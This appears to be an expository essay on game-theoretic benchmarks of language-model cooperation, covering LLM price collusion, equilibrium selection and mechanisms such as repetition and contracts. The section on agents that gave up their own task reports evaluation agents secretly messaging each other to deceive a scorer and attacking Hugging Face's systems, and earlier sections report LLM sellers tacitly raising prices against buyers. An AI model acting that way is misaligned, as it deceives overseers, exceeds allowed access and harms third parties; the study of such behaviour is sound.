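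*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a market with four sellers, where each unit costs 1 to produce. Raising the price from the Nash level of 1.33 to the monopoly level of 2.05 increases each seller's profit from 0.08 to 0.20. This too is a social dilemma for the sellers, because one that undercuts to 1.50 while the others hold the monopoly price earns 0.34. By Lee's formulas, the four sellers gain 0.48 in total and the buyers lose 0.66 when the price moves from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

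Each seller was a language model prompted to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not mention coordination, and the sellers could not communicate, though they could see each other's past prices. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with as little reasoning as the provider allowed, and ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The results below cover the last 50 periods of the markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

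| Model | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |

The GPT sellers look the most competitive on the index but charged the highest prices, so far above the monopoly level that many buyers bought nothing. They overshot, like the players in the collective-risk game who gave far too much, and Lee reports prices alongside the index to catch such cases. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3.00, which was bad for buyers and earned each seller less than half its Nash profit. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

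An average index also doesn't show how the sellers divide the gain. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached 0.92, close to the best possible result for the group. But in mixed markets, the Gemini sellers earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers beside them. The Gemini sellers opened with the highest prices and did most to keep prices up, while the others priced slightly lower and took more of the customers. Gemini was arguably the most cooperative seller, but DeepSeek profited most from the high prices.

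Earlier experiments with two sellers found the same tendency. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran GPT-4 sellers for 300 periods with one of two prompts. Both prompts asked for long-run profit and led to prices above the Nash level. The sellers came close to monopoly profits with the prompt that just repeated the importance of profit, and set lower prices with the one that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A later version of the paper reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

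The researchers also looked for a reason by replacing some of the plans the agents had written for themselves with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set prices higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A seller that keeps its price up to avoid a price war is protecting its own profit, but it will still score as a good cooperator.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the auction experiment. It varied how far ahead the prompt told the sellers to look. Two short-sighted sellers priced at about the Nash level, two patient sellers priced 22% above it, and a mixed pair priced about 10% above it. Yao and colleagues had likewise found Nash play when the prompt asked for the best result in a single round. Similar short-term prompts therefore produce "selfish" agents in one study and competitive agents that benefit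 consumers in the other.

Cooperation within teams and collusion between sellers are also similar in that both can depend on what the agents see. In larger groups, Yao and colleagues' agents failed to cooperate if they saw only the sum of everyone's choices. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were only 7% above the Nash level when one seller had less data on its competitor's past prices. Bichler and colleagues report that agents could keep prices high if they set a price every period from a full record of past prices, but agents that periodically chose a range of prices from summaries of their own profits moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. A manager who wants a team to share a budget would therefore give its members the full record, while a regulator who wants sellers to compete might limit how much of the record they see.

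The 41-model study has no buyers or sellers outside its games, so an agent that cares about everyone the outcome affects and one that is good at joining a cartel would both score well, and the scores cannot distinguish them.

### Agents that gave up their own task

A case from July 2026 raises the same problem outside economic games. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to deceive the program they expected to score them.

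Some agents ran experiments for the others that put their own tasks at risk. One accepted a test even though it could not recover if the test failed. Another promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the information would save hundreds of others. The second agent gave in, and its reasoning included the words "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". Others were less willing, and one removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit to the group.

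This resembles a player that gives up its own payoff to raise the total. But several of the agents that went ahead believed they had little or no chance of a passing score, so by their own estimate they gave up very little. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses for the behavior: agents are trained to please, which makes them give in to pressure; human writing contains many examples of self-sacrifice; and training rewards agents for a group's success.

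The sacrifices gave the other agents information that might help them get past a check of how they had solved their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so even the group had little to gain. The sacrifices also did not serve OpenAI's purpose, which was to find out what each agent could do by itself. About 700 of the agents went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn more about the scorer.

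## When the efficient outcome is itself an equilibrium

Kumar and colleagues call near-Nash play "strategic individualism", which implies that a player has to choose between its own payoff and the group's. That is true in the common pool game. In the weakest-link, collective risk and O-ring games, the group optimum is itself a Nash equilibrium, as it is when everyone hunts stag in the stag hunt, so a selfish player that expects the others to do their part does best by doing its own.

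### Checking the three games

In the weakest-link game, where the payoff is twice the lowest effort minus one's own, each player earns 10 if all ten choose 10. A player that drops to 9 lowers the minimum and earns 18 − 9 = 9, and it loses another point with every further step down. If all ten choose 0, each earns 0, and a player that raises its effort to 1 earns −1 because the minimum is still 0. The levels in between are stable too. If everyone chooses 6, each earns 6, and a player that moves to 5 or 7 earns 5. The game therefore has eleven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort, one for each whole number from 0 to 10.

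In the collective-risk game, if every player gives a fair share of 10 tokens over the whole game, each keeps 90 for certain. If one player gives nothing instead, the group misses its target of 100, and that player expects to keep only 50. Giving 9 is even worse, because the group still misses the target and the player expects to keep only 45.5. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a lone player could meet the target only by giving all 100 of its tokens, which would leave it with nothing instead of an expected 50.

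Unequal splits can also be efficient equilibria. If four players give 25 each and six give nothing, the group still reaches the target and the total payoff is the same. The four keep 75 each, more than the 50 they could expect if they stopped giving. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* characterises the equilibria of its own version of the game and describes the efficient benchmark as "neither a unique equilibrium nor a prediction of individual play".

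Kumar and colleagues call free-riding the "one-shot" equilibrium of collective risk. It would be the only equilibrium if the agents played a single round with 10 tokens each, because reaching the target of 100 would take every token and leave no savings to protect. But they play ten rounds, and reaching the target takes only a tenth of the tokens they receive.

In O-ring, each worker earns 14 if all ten withdraw 6. If one of them withdraws 5 instead, its team's output falls from about 54 to

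1,000 × 0.705 × 0.6⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 46.

That is below the threshold of 50, so the system fails and that worker earns −5. Withdrawing nothing would be better, but the worker would earn only 0, still far below 14. Everyone withdrawing 0 is also an equilibrium, because a worker that withdraws anything lowers its own payoff while its team still produces nothing. A worker can gain by free-riding in O-ring when the others do more than they need to. If everyone else withdraws 10, a worker can withdraw 1, both teams still succeed, and it earns 19 instead of 10.

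The next table adds the common pool and public goods for comparison.

| Game | Payoff at the low equilibrium | Payoff at the group optimum | Most a player can earn by doing less for the group while the others stay at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Collective risk | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| O-ring | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Common pool | 10 | 30 | 37 |
| Public goods | 10 | 20 | 26 |

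Only in the last two games does a player gain by leaving the group optimum.

This makes the distance score hard to interpret. Ten players who all choose 6 in weakest-link are at a Nash equilibrium, yet their score is 0.4, as if they were somewhere between equilibrium and cooperation. Every score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 corresponds to an equilibrium of that game. A low score shows that the players chose high effort, but not that they resisted any temptation.

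The models' results are consistent with this. In Kumar and colleagues' regression, play is closer to the optimum than in collective risk by 0.52 in weakest-link, 0.31 in O-ring, 0.15 in public goods and 0.05 in the common pool. The models thus came closest to the optimum in two games where a selfish player has reason to aim for it. Collective risk does not fit the pattern, but some models missed its optimum by giving far too much.

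### How the study picks one equilibrium

A scale needs a single Nash reference point, and Kumar and colleagues describe theirs as the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, an idea John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria. In a game with two players and two equilibria, each player would lose something by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of those two losses is larger. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium drops from 4 to 3, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium drops from 3 to 0, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and hare is risk-dominant.

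Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, explains risk dominance in terms of beliefs. Roughly, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose actions are best responses to the wider range of beliefs about the other players. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is a player's best response only if they believe the other player is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too.

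The same test doesn't favor either equilibrium in a two-player weakest-link game. If the players choose between 0 and 10, a player who leaves either equilibrium loses 10, so the products of the players' losses are equal. The low equilibrium becomes risk-dominant only in a larger group. With ten players, a player who chooses 10 gains 10 if all nine others do the same and loses 10 if any of them chooses 0, so choosing 10 is better on average only if the chance that all nine choose 10 is above one half. If the others decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to choose 10. If each is only 50% likely to, the chance that all nine do is 1 in 512.

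In Harsanyi and Selten's definition for larger groups, each player starts with the deliberately naive belief that the others will either all choose high or all choose low, and treats every probability of "all high" as equally likely. In weakest-link, high is the better choice for half of those probabilities, so each player's starting probability of choosing high is 50%. Each player then works out its best response to nine opponents who independently choose high with that probability. The table applies this definition to the three games, assuming that each player chooses once between its part of the group optimum and nothing.

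| Game | Chance of all nine others doing their part that makes it worthwhile | Chance under the starting beliefs | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Above 50% | 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.2% | Low |
| O-ring | Above 30% | 0.7⁹ ≈ 4% | Low |
| Collective risk | Above 11% | (8/9)⁹ ≈ 35% | Group optimum |

Kumar and colleagues call their reference point in the collective risk game "risk-dominant", but this seems to be the wrong term, and they show no calculation. A fair share is only 10 tokens and protects 90, so even a player who is fairly doubtful about the others should give it. Trusting the others is even less risky in the real game because players can give one token at a time and watch the total. A player that gives one token in the first round and stops when nobody else gives loses half a token on average.

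As Crawford explains, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave priority to payoff dominance over risk dominance. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone than all the others, which in weakest-link is the one where everyone chooses 10. A study that followed the whole theory would use the same number for its Nash reference and its group optimum, so calculating the distance score would require dividing by zero.

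Using the low equilibrium as a benchmark therefore assumes that the typical individualist doubts the others will all do their part. An equally selfish player that trusts them will choose 10 in weakest-link and score as a perfect cooperator.

### What people do in weakest-link

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the experiment on which Kumar and colleagues based their game. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and learned only the group's minimum after each round. As in the 41-model study, a unit of the minimum was worth twice what a unit of effort cost. Each student earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when the minimum was 1 earned $0.10.

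Most students began with fairly high efforts. In the first round, 31% chose 7, 32% chose 5 and only 2% chose 1, according to *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991). Yet within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1.

Economists usually call this a coordination failure, meaning that the players settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one. Selfishness explains it poorly, because the students who chose 1 earned about half of what they could have. The results under other rules also suggest that the students were uncertain about each other's choices. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% did so by the fifth. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Among those who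 kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. These students could influence their partner's later choices, so group size was not the only difference. But even when students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend and did not fall to 1.

Crawford shows how small doubts can pull a large group down. Suppose 14 players are above the current minimum and each has a 5% chance of going below it in the next round. The chance that at least one does so is

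1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

But the minimum rises only if everyone at the bottom moves up together and nobody else drops to their old level. In the large groups, this happened in one round out of 102.

A later experiment by the same team suggests that even competition for profit can solve the problem, without players becoming less selfish. Payoffs depended on the median effort of nine players. Without an auction, all six groups settled on an inefficient equilibrium. When the researchers auctioned the nine places among 18 people before each round, bidders in all eight groups pushed the price so high that they could earn it back only at the best equilibrium, and they reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Crawford's interpretation is that each player could infer from the price what the others expected and intended to do.

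Kumar and colleagues write that people "consistently converge" to low effort, citing van Huyck and colleagues and a survey by Giovanna Devetag and Andreas Ortmann. The 2006 working-paper version of that survey, *When and Why?*, confirms that several other teams found the same decline in effort with similar payoffs. However, it concludes that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", because many changes prevent it, including smaller groups, lower effort costs, more rounds and a chance to talk beforehand.

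Devetag and Ortmann also describe a stag-hunt experiment in which a recommendation from the experimenter was enough to produce the efficient equilibrium. The sentence in the weakest-link prompt that names 10 as the best choice may have a similar effect, by giving each agent a reason to expect the others to choose 10.

### What the label can still mean

The low equilibrium is still a bad outcome, so it is useful to know which models end up there. When all ten players choose the same effort in weakest-link, the distance score equals the share of the possible gain they miss. Someone choosing a model for a team may not care whether its agents hold back out of selfishness or distrust, since the work suffers either way. Theory also gives reason to take the low equilibrium seriously. Crawford describes a model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player is very slightly unsure of the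 others' payoffs. In a large stag hunt, that small doubt makes low effort the only reasonable choice.

Low effort can even be evidence about an agent's motives, if one knows what the agent expects. Consider an agent in the weakest-link game that values every player's payoff as much as its own and chooses between 0 and 10. If the other nine all choose 10, its own choice of 10 raises the total payoff from −90 to 100. If any of them chooses 0, its effort wastes 10 tokens. Such an agent should choose 10 whenever the chance that all nine others do so is above 5%, while a selfish agent should do so only when the chance is above 50%. At 20%, only the selfish agent chooses 0, but at 1% both choose 0, and at 90% both choose 10.

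To use this difference, researchers would have to ask the agents for their predictions. Van Huyck and colleagues collected such predictions from their students, and Crawford cites them as evidence of how uncertain the students were at the start. The prompts in the 41-model study don't ask for predictions. One prompt variant asked agents to consider what the other players were thinking, and it moved play 0.035 closer to the optimum on average across the games. In a coordination game, this change could come from greater trust without any change in the agent's preferences.

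The common pool with sanctions is a borderline case. Suppose that all ten players plan to take nothing, and that each plans to spend one token on punishing any member of its own group who takes some. A player that takes 10 gains 7 but loses 8 to sanctions from the four other members of its group. Nobody gains by taking tokens, so restraint is a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, and no player has to pay for a sanction while it lasts. Game theorists usually dismiss equilibria of this kind because the threat is empty, since a selfish player has no reason to pay for the punishment once someone has taken the tokens. The study's Nash reference of 10 holds only if one dismisses this equilibrium.

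The remaining two games are the common pool without sanctions and the public goods game. When played once, each has a single equilibrium, which leaves everyone worse off than the group optimum. "Strategic individualism" can be taken literally in these games, because taking tokens from the pool, or keeping one's own, lowers the group's total whatever the others do. A player that understands the rules and cares about that total would therefore not do either just because it doubted the other players.

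## How repetition and contracts turn cooperation into equilibrium play

If the agents in the common pool or public goods game expect to play again, an agent's choice now can affect what the others do later, so cooperating can be the best response even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

The two agents with the data files each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose that after every round, each agent sees what the other did, and there is a fixed chance δ of another round. One strategy for this repeated game is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until either agent defects, then defects in every later round.

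Against an agent that uses grim trigger, defecting gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). The expected number of later rounds is δ ÷ (1 − δ), so defecting doesn't pay if

δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ ½.

If the chance of another round is at least one half, two agents that both use grim trigger are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round. Unlike the threat of sanctions in the common pool, this threat is credible, because once both agents have switched to defecting, defecting is each one's best response to the other. The equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that it holds from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expected to reach.

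The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Roughly, if the future matters enough, almost any average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Some of these equilibria are unfair. For example, the two agents could cooperate except in every third round, when the first exploits the second, and both could defect for good if either breaks this pattern. The first would average 2.33 and the second 1.33, which is still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. This pattern is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least about 83%. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever that chance is.

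With an 80% chance of another round after each one, the agents play five rounds on average. The table shows their expected total payoffs if each picks either grim trigger or constant defection at the start.

| | Second agent: grim trigger | Second agent: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **First agent: always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt in which cooperating is fairly safe, because grim trigger is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is more than 25% likely to use it. Between these two strategies, cooperation is the risk-dominant equilibrium, so it would be selected by the rule Kumar and colleagues say they use to choose their Nash reference.

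### A known last round

The argument for grim trigger fails if both agents know which round is the last. Nothing follows that round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round, which is called backward induction, shows that they defect in every round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has a short proof of this kind for a game in which players can pay to help one another. Swistak (2025) writes in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a dilemma whose length is common knowledge has "a single inefficient equilibrium", just like the one-shot game.

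In the 41-model study, each prompt includes the round number and the total number of rounds, but Kumar and colleagues compare the models' choices with the equilibrium of a single round. Backward induction justifies that comparison in the common pool and public goods games, but only because the agents know when the game ends.

Giving a constant chance of another round instead would be a small change to the prompt, but it could make the group optimum a Nash equilibrium in both games without changing the payoffs of each round. In the common pool, a player that takes 10 while the others take nothing earns 37 instead of 30 in that round, but would then earn 10 instead of 30 in every later round if the others responded by taking everything. Universal restraint is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 26%. In public goods, the chance must be at least 38%.

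Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the others will follow it to the end. Consider a selfish agent in the five-round common pool that expects the other nine to take nothing until somebody takes tokens. It would earn 37 + 4 × 10 = 77 by taking 10 every round, but 4 × 30 + 37 = 157 by taking nothing for four rounds and 10 in the last. If all ten agents are copies that reason this way, they take nothing for four rounds and empty the pool in the fifth. They take an average of 2 tokens per round and have a distance score of 0.2, which just meets the study's cut-off for near-Pareto play. Agents that take 2 tokens in every round get the same score.

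Small models may not use backward induction at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters could identify the last round but still contributed its usual amount in it at all but one of the randomness settings tested. People usually cut their contributions somewhat in the last round, so a model that ignores the end of the game will look generous there, whatever the reason for its contribution.

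Researchers can also choose the wrong benchmark by overlooking what they told the agents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct such a mistake in the first version of their own paper. Their models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds, cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid moves, and kept cooperating until the end. The first version compared this with always defecting, which is the equilibrium when players know which round is last. But the prompt gave only the current round number, not when the game would end. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium in such a game, so the result was not evidence that the models had departed from equilibrium play.

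### Four ways to change a dilemma

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests how the same models play the same dilemmas under different rules. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total points, used neutral labels for the actions, and didn't name the games.

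| Dilemma | Rules | Each earns if all defect | Each earns if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | As with the data files | 1 | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two players name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the lower player gets the lower number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest more, while the other decides whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |
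| Public goods | Three players each keep or contribute 1 point. Contributions grow by half and all three share them equally | 1 | 1.5 |

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability and saw the last three rounds. That is enough to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains 1 but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, even if punishment lasts only three rounds.

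In the reputation setting, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, this extra information matters because players need to know whether a partner's past defection was punishment for another player's defection.

The third mechanism was a mediator that could play on an agent's behalf. Each agent proposed a mediator, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate its move to the winning mediator. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating to it is never worse than defecting. It is better if the other agent also delegates, because both then get 2 instead of 1.

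Contracts, the last mechanism, let the agents agree on payments that depended on their actions. The agents proposed contracts and voted on them in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed. Suppose a contract requires any defector to pay the other agent 2 points. A lone defector then ends with 1 and the lone cooperator with 2, while the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay the same. Each agent therefore earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is now the group optimum, so a distance score has no gap between the two to measure.

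Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome of a one-shot game is better for every player than one of the game's Nash equilibria, mediation or contracts let the players get that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough and the players can see the whole history. For the simpler version of reputation, and for the short histories used in the experiment, they prove a weaker result, which gives a Nash equilibrium that may rely on threats that players would not carry out.

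The proofs use versions of grim trigger, where everyone defects as punishment if a player leaves the plan. The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract, so the models still had to find the better one.

### What the same models did under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The first column of results averages over all four dilemmas and all pairings or groups of models.

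| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated to any real extent, about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. In a stag hunt run as a check, the models averaged 3.7 out of a possible 5 points with no mechanism and 4.8 with repetition.

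The averages combine games with very different results. Repetition recovered 89% of the possible gain in the trust game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 36% in the traveler's dilemma and 33% in public goods, where a player has to keep two others cooperating at once. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

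For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that starts with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average become more common, but the models themselves don't change. With no mechanism, this selection drives out the more cooperative models, and payoffs fall even lower. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that cooperate badly, and the population ends up with nearly all of the possible gain.

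A model's cooperation ranking in one-shot games can be a poor guide to how well it does once a mechanism is added. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without a mechanism, but with mediation its average payoff was 0.24, the lowest of the six models, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. GPT-4o often failed to delegate even when it had worked out that delegating was the dominant choice, and its stated reason was sometimes that it wanted to "stay unpredictable". At least some of its cooperation in the one-shot games may also have been random.

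The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Gemini without reasoning gave none. Under the mechanisms, the most common reasons for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Without a mechanism, hardly any model mentioned trust or the others' welfare. This is to be expected, since the models were told to maximise their own points. Their written reasons also may not be what produced their choices.

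Another result fits less well with the idea that the models calculated their incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more under the simpler reputation rule when the chance of another round was 70% than when it was 90%, though a game likely to end sooner gives them less reason to protect a reputation. With repetition, the chance of another round made little difference, but the theory doesn't predict a change over the range Tewolde and colleagues tested. They tried only 70%, 80% and 90%, all above the 50% at which grim trigger can start to sustain cooperation.

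### Cooperating only when it pays

The six models' average payoff, converted to a distance score, falls from 0.93 with no mechanism to 0.20 with contracts. The models and the instruction were the same, so a researcher using the 41-model study's labels would call them strategic individualists without a mechanism and, narrowly, effective cooperators with contracts. Near-Nash play in a one-shot dilemma may therefore reflect only that the rules gave the agent no way to make cooperation worthwhile, and it doesn't show that the agent is unwilling to cooperate.

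One can reply that an agent that cooperates only when it benefits is exactly what people mean by an individualist. Kumar and colleagues mention a definition of cooperation as "the willingness to incur personal costs to benefit a group", and under a good contract, cooperating requires no such sacrifice. On this view, the *CoopEval* models were individualists throughout, and the contracts only changed what an individualist should do.

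That is a fair description of how most of these models behaved when instructed to maximise their own points. But it doesn't justify the distance score, because an individualist in this sense can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the rules. A team of such agents would work well while its members expected to meet again or had a binding contract, but they might stop cooperating on the last task before a deadline.

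The last round is thus a natural place to look for the difference. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso used ten-round games with an announced end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and at least 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. A selfish player would act as Gemini did if it expected cooperation to be returned until the end. The same is true of the agents in Yao and colleagues' quantity game that went back to their best response in the last round.

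Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may not have applied backward induction. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Across all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. A model that kept to these rates and ignored the approaching end of the game would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about 60% of its partners had cooperated in the ninth. The strongest models also played each game only once against each of several fixed strategies, so the estimates are rough.

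A better test would vary the chance of another round from below the one-half threshold to above it, and also vary whether anyone benefits from the partner's points. The table gives the predictions for the game with the data files, after several rounds of mutual cooperation with a partner that uses grim trigger.

| Situation | Selfish agent | Agent that values the partner's payoff as much as its own | Agent that cooperates out of habit |
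|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of another round | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 20% chance of another round | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Announced last round | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Announced last round, and the partner is a program whose points go to nobody | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

The researchers would also need to ask each agent, before it chooses, whether its choice could still affect later rounds. An agent that answers yes in an announced last round may cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

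## Why an agent may play near the Nash equilibrium

An agent that takes ten tokens from the common pool in an announced last round cannot be protecting its future earnings. It may not care about the other players, its prompt may have told it to earn as much as it can, or it may recognise the game and give the textbook answer. In a weakest-link game, even an agent that cares a lot about the others will choose zero effort if it expects one of them to do so. Some agents reach the equilibrium because they are good at working out best responses, and others because they have a habit that happens to match it.

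The label "strategic individualism" fits only an agent that understands the game and puts itself first. But an agent can put itself first to varying degrees, and it must care much more about the other players in some games than in others before it will cooperate.

### One agent, two labels

Suppose an agent adds *w* times every other player's payoff to its own and picks the action with the highest sum. The agent cares only about its own payoff if *w* is 0 and values everyone's payoff equally if *w* is 1.

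In the common pool, taking one more token gains the agent 0.7 and costs the nine other players 0.3 each, or 2.7 in all. The agent leaves the token in the pool if

2.7*w* > 0.7, which means *w* > 0.26.

In the public goods game, giving a token to the group pool costs the agent 0.6 and brings the four other members of its group 0.4 each, or 1.6 in all. The agent gives the token if

1.6*w* > 0.6, which means *w* > 0.375.

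An agent with *w* = 0.3 therefore takes nothing from the common pool and keeps all its tokens in the public goods game. Its distance score is 0 in the common pool and 1 in public goods, so it gets both labels even though its values are the same in both games. The scores differ because the agent gives up less to help others in the common pool, as the table shows.

| Choice | Cost to the agent | Gain to the others | Cooperates if *w* is above |
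|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a token in the common pool | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Giving a token to the group pool | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.375 |
| Cleaning the other agent's data file | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Giving a token to the global pool instead of keeping it | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.63 |

The second row assumes groups of five. Kumar and colleagues also give group sizes of four and eight for the public goods game. The threshold would be 0.33 for groups of four and 0.43 for groups of eight, so an agent with *w* = 0.3 keeps its tokens at all three sizes.

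Changing only the number of players can change the label. Kumar and colleagues also ran the common pool with two groups of three. If the tokens left in the pool still triple, each of the six players gets back half a token for every token left, and the threshold falls to 0.2. An agent with *w* = 0.25 would take nothing from the pool when playing with five others, but would take its whole share when playing with nine.

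No value of *w* produces the reverse pattern, in which an agent gives to its group but takes everything it can from the common pool. An agent that cares only about its own group could do this. A weight of 0.375 on its four group mates is enough to make it give to the group pool. When it takes a token from the common pool, those group mates lose 1.2 in total, so it leaves the token there only if its weight on them is above 0.58.

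In all these games, the agent's best choice does not depend on what it expects from the others. In weakest-link it does. Even an agent with *w* = 1 should choose 0 if it is sure that another player will. As the earlier calculation for this game showed, such an agent should choose 10 over 0 if the chance that all nine others choose 10 is above 5%, while a selfish agent needs a chance above 50%. For any weight *w* and chance *P*, the condition is

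20*P* × (1 + 9*w*) > 10.

For *w* = 0.3, *P* has to be above about 14%. The same agent could therefore be at either end of the scale in this game, depending on what it believes about the other players.

### Points on the page and what players care about

The equilibrium depends on what the players care about, not on the points in the instructions, as it did for the two agents that valued each other's credits. A player's utility is a number that represents everything it cares about. For ten agents with *w* = 0.3, taking nothing from the common pool is each agent's best response to anything the others do, so it is the only equilibrium of the game in utilities. Their distance score is still 0, which means they are as far as possible from the Nash equilibrium of the game in points.

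Concern for others can turn one game into another. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator nothing. For an agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of *w* = 0.3, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.9, and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.3. The agent should therefore defect if it expects cooperation and cooperate if it expects defection. Two such agents are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. If one of these agents defects and the other cooperates, few observers would guess that they have the same values.

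One way to find out an agent's utilities is to infer them from its choices, an approach that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. On this view, an agent that takes a token when it could have left it reveals that it prefers taking it, and its utility is only a summary of such preferences. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that these definitions make anyone who chooses consistently a maximiser of their own utility, whether they are a miser or a saint. The claim that people pursue their own interests then becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

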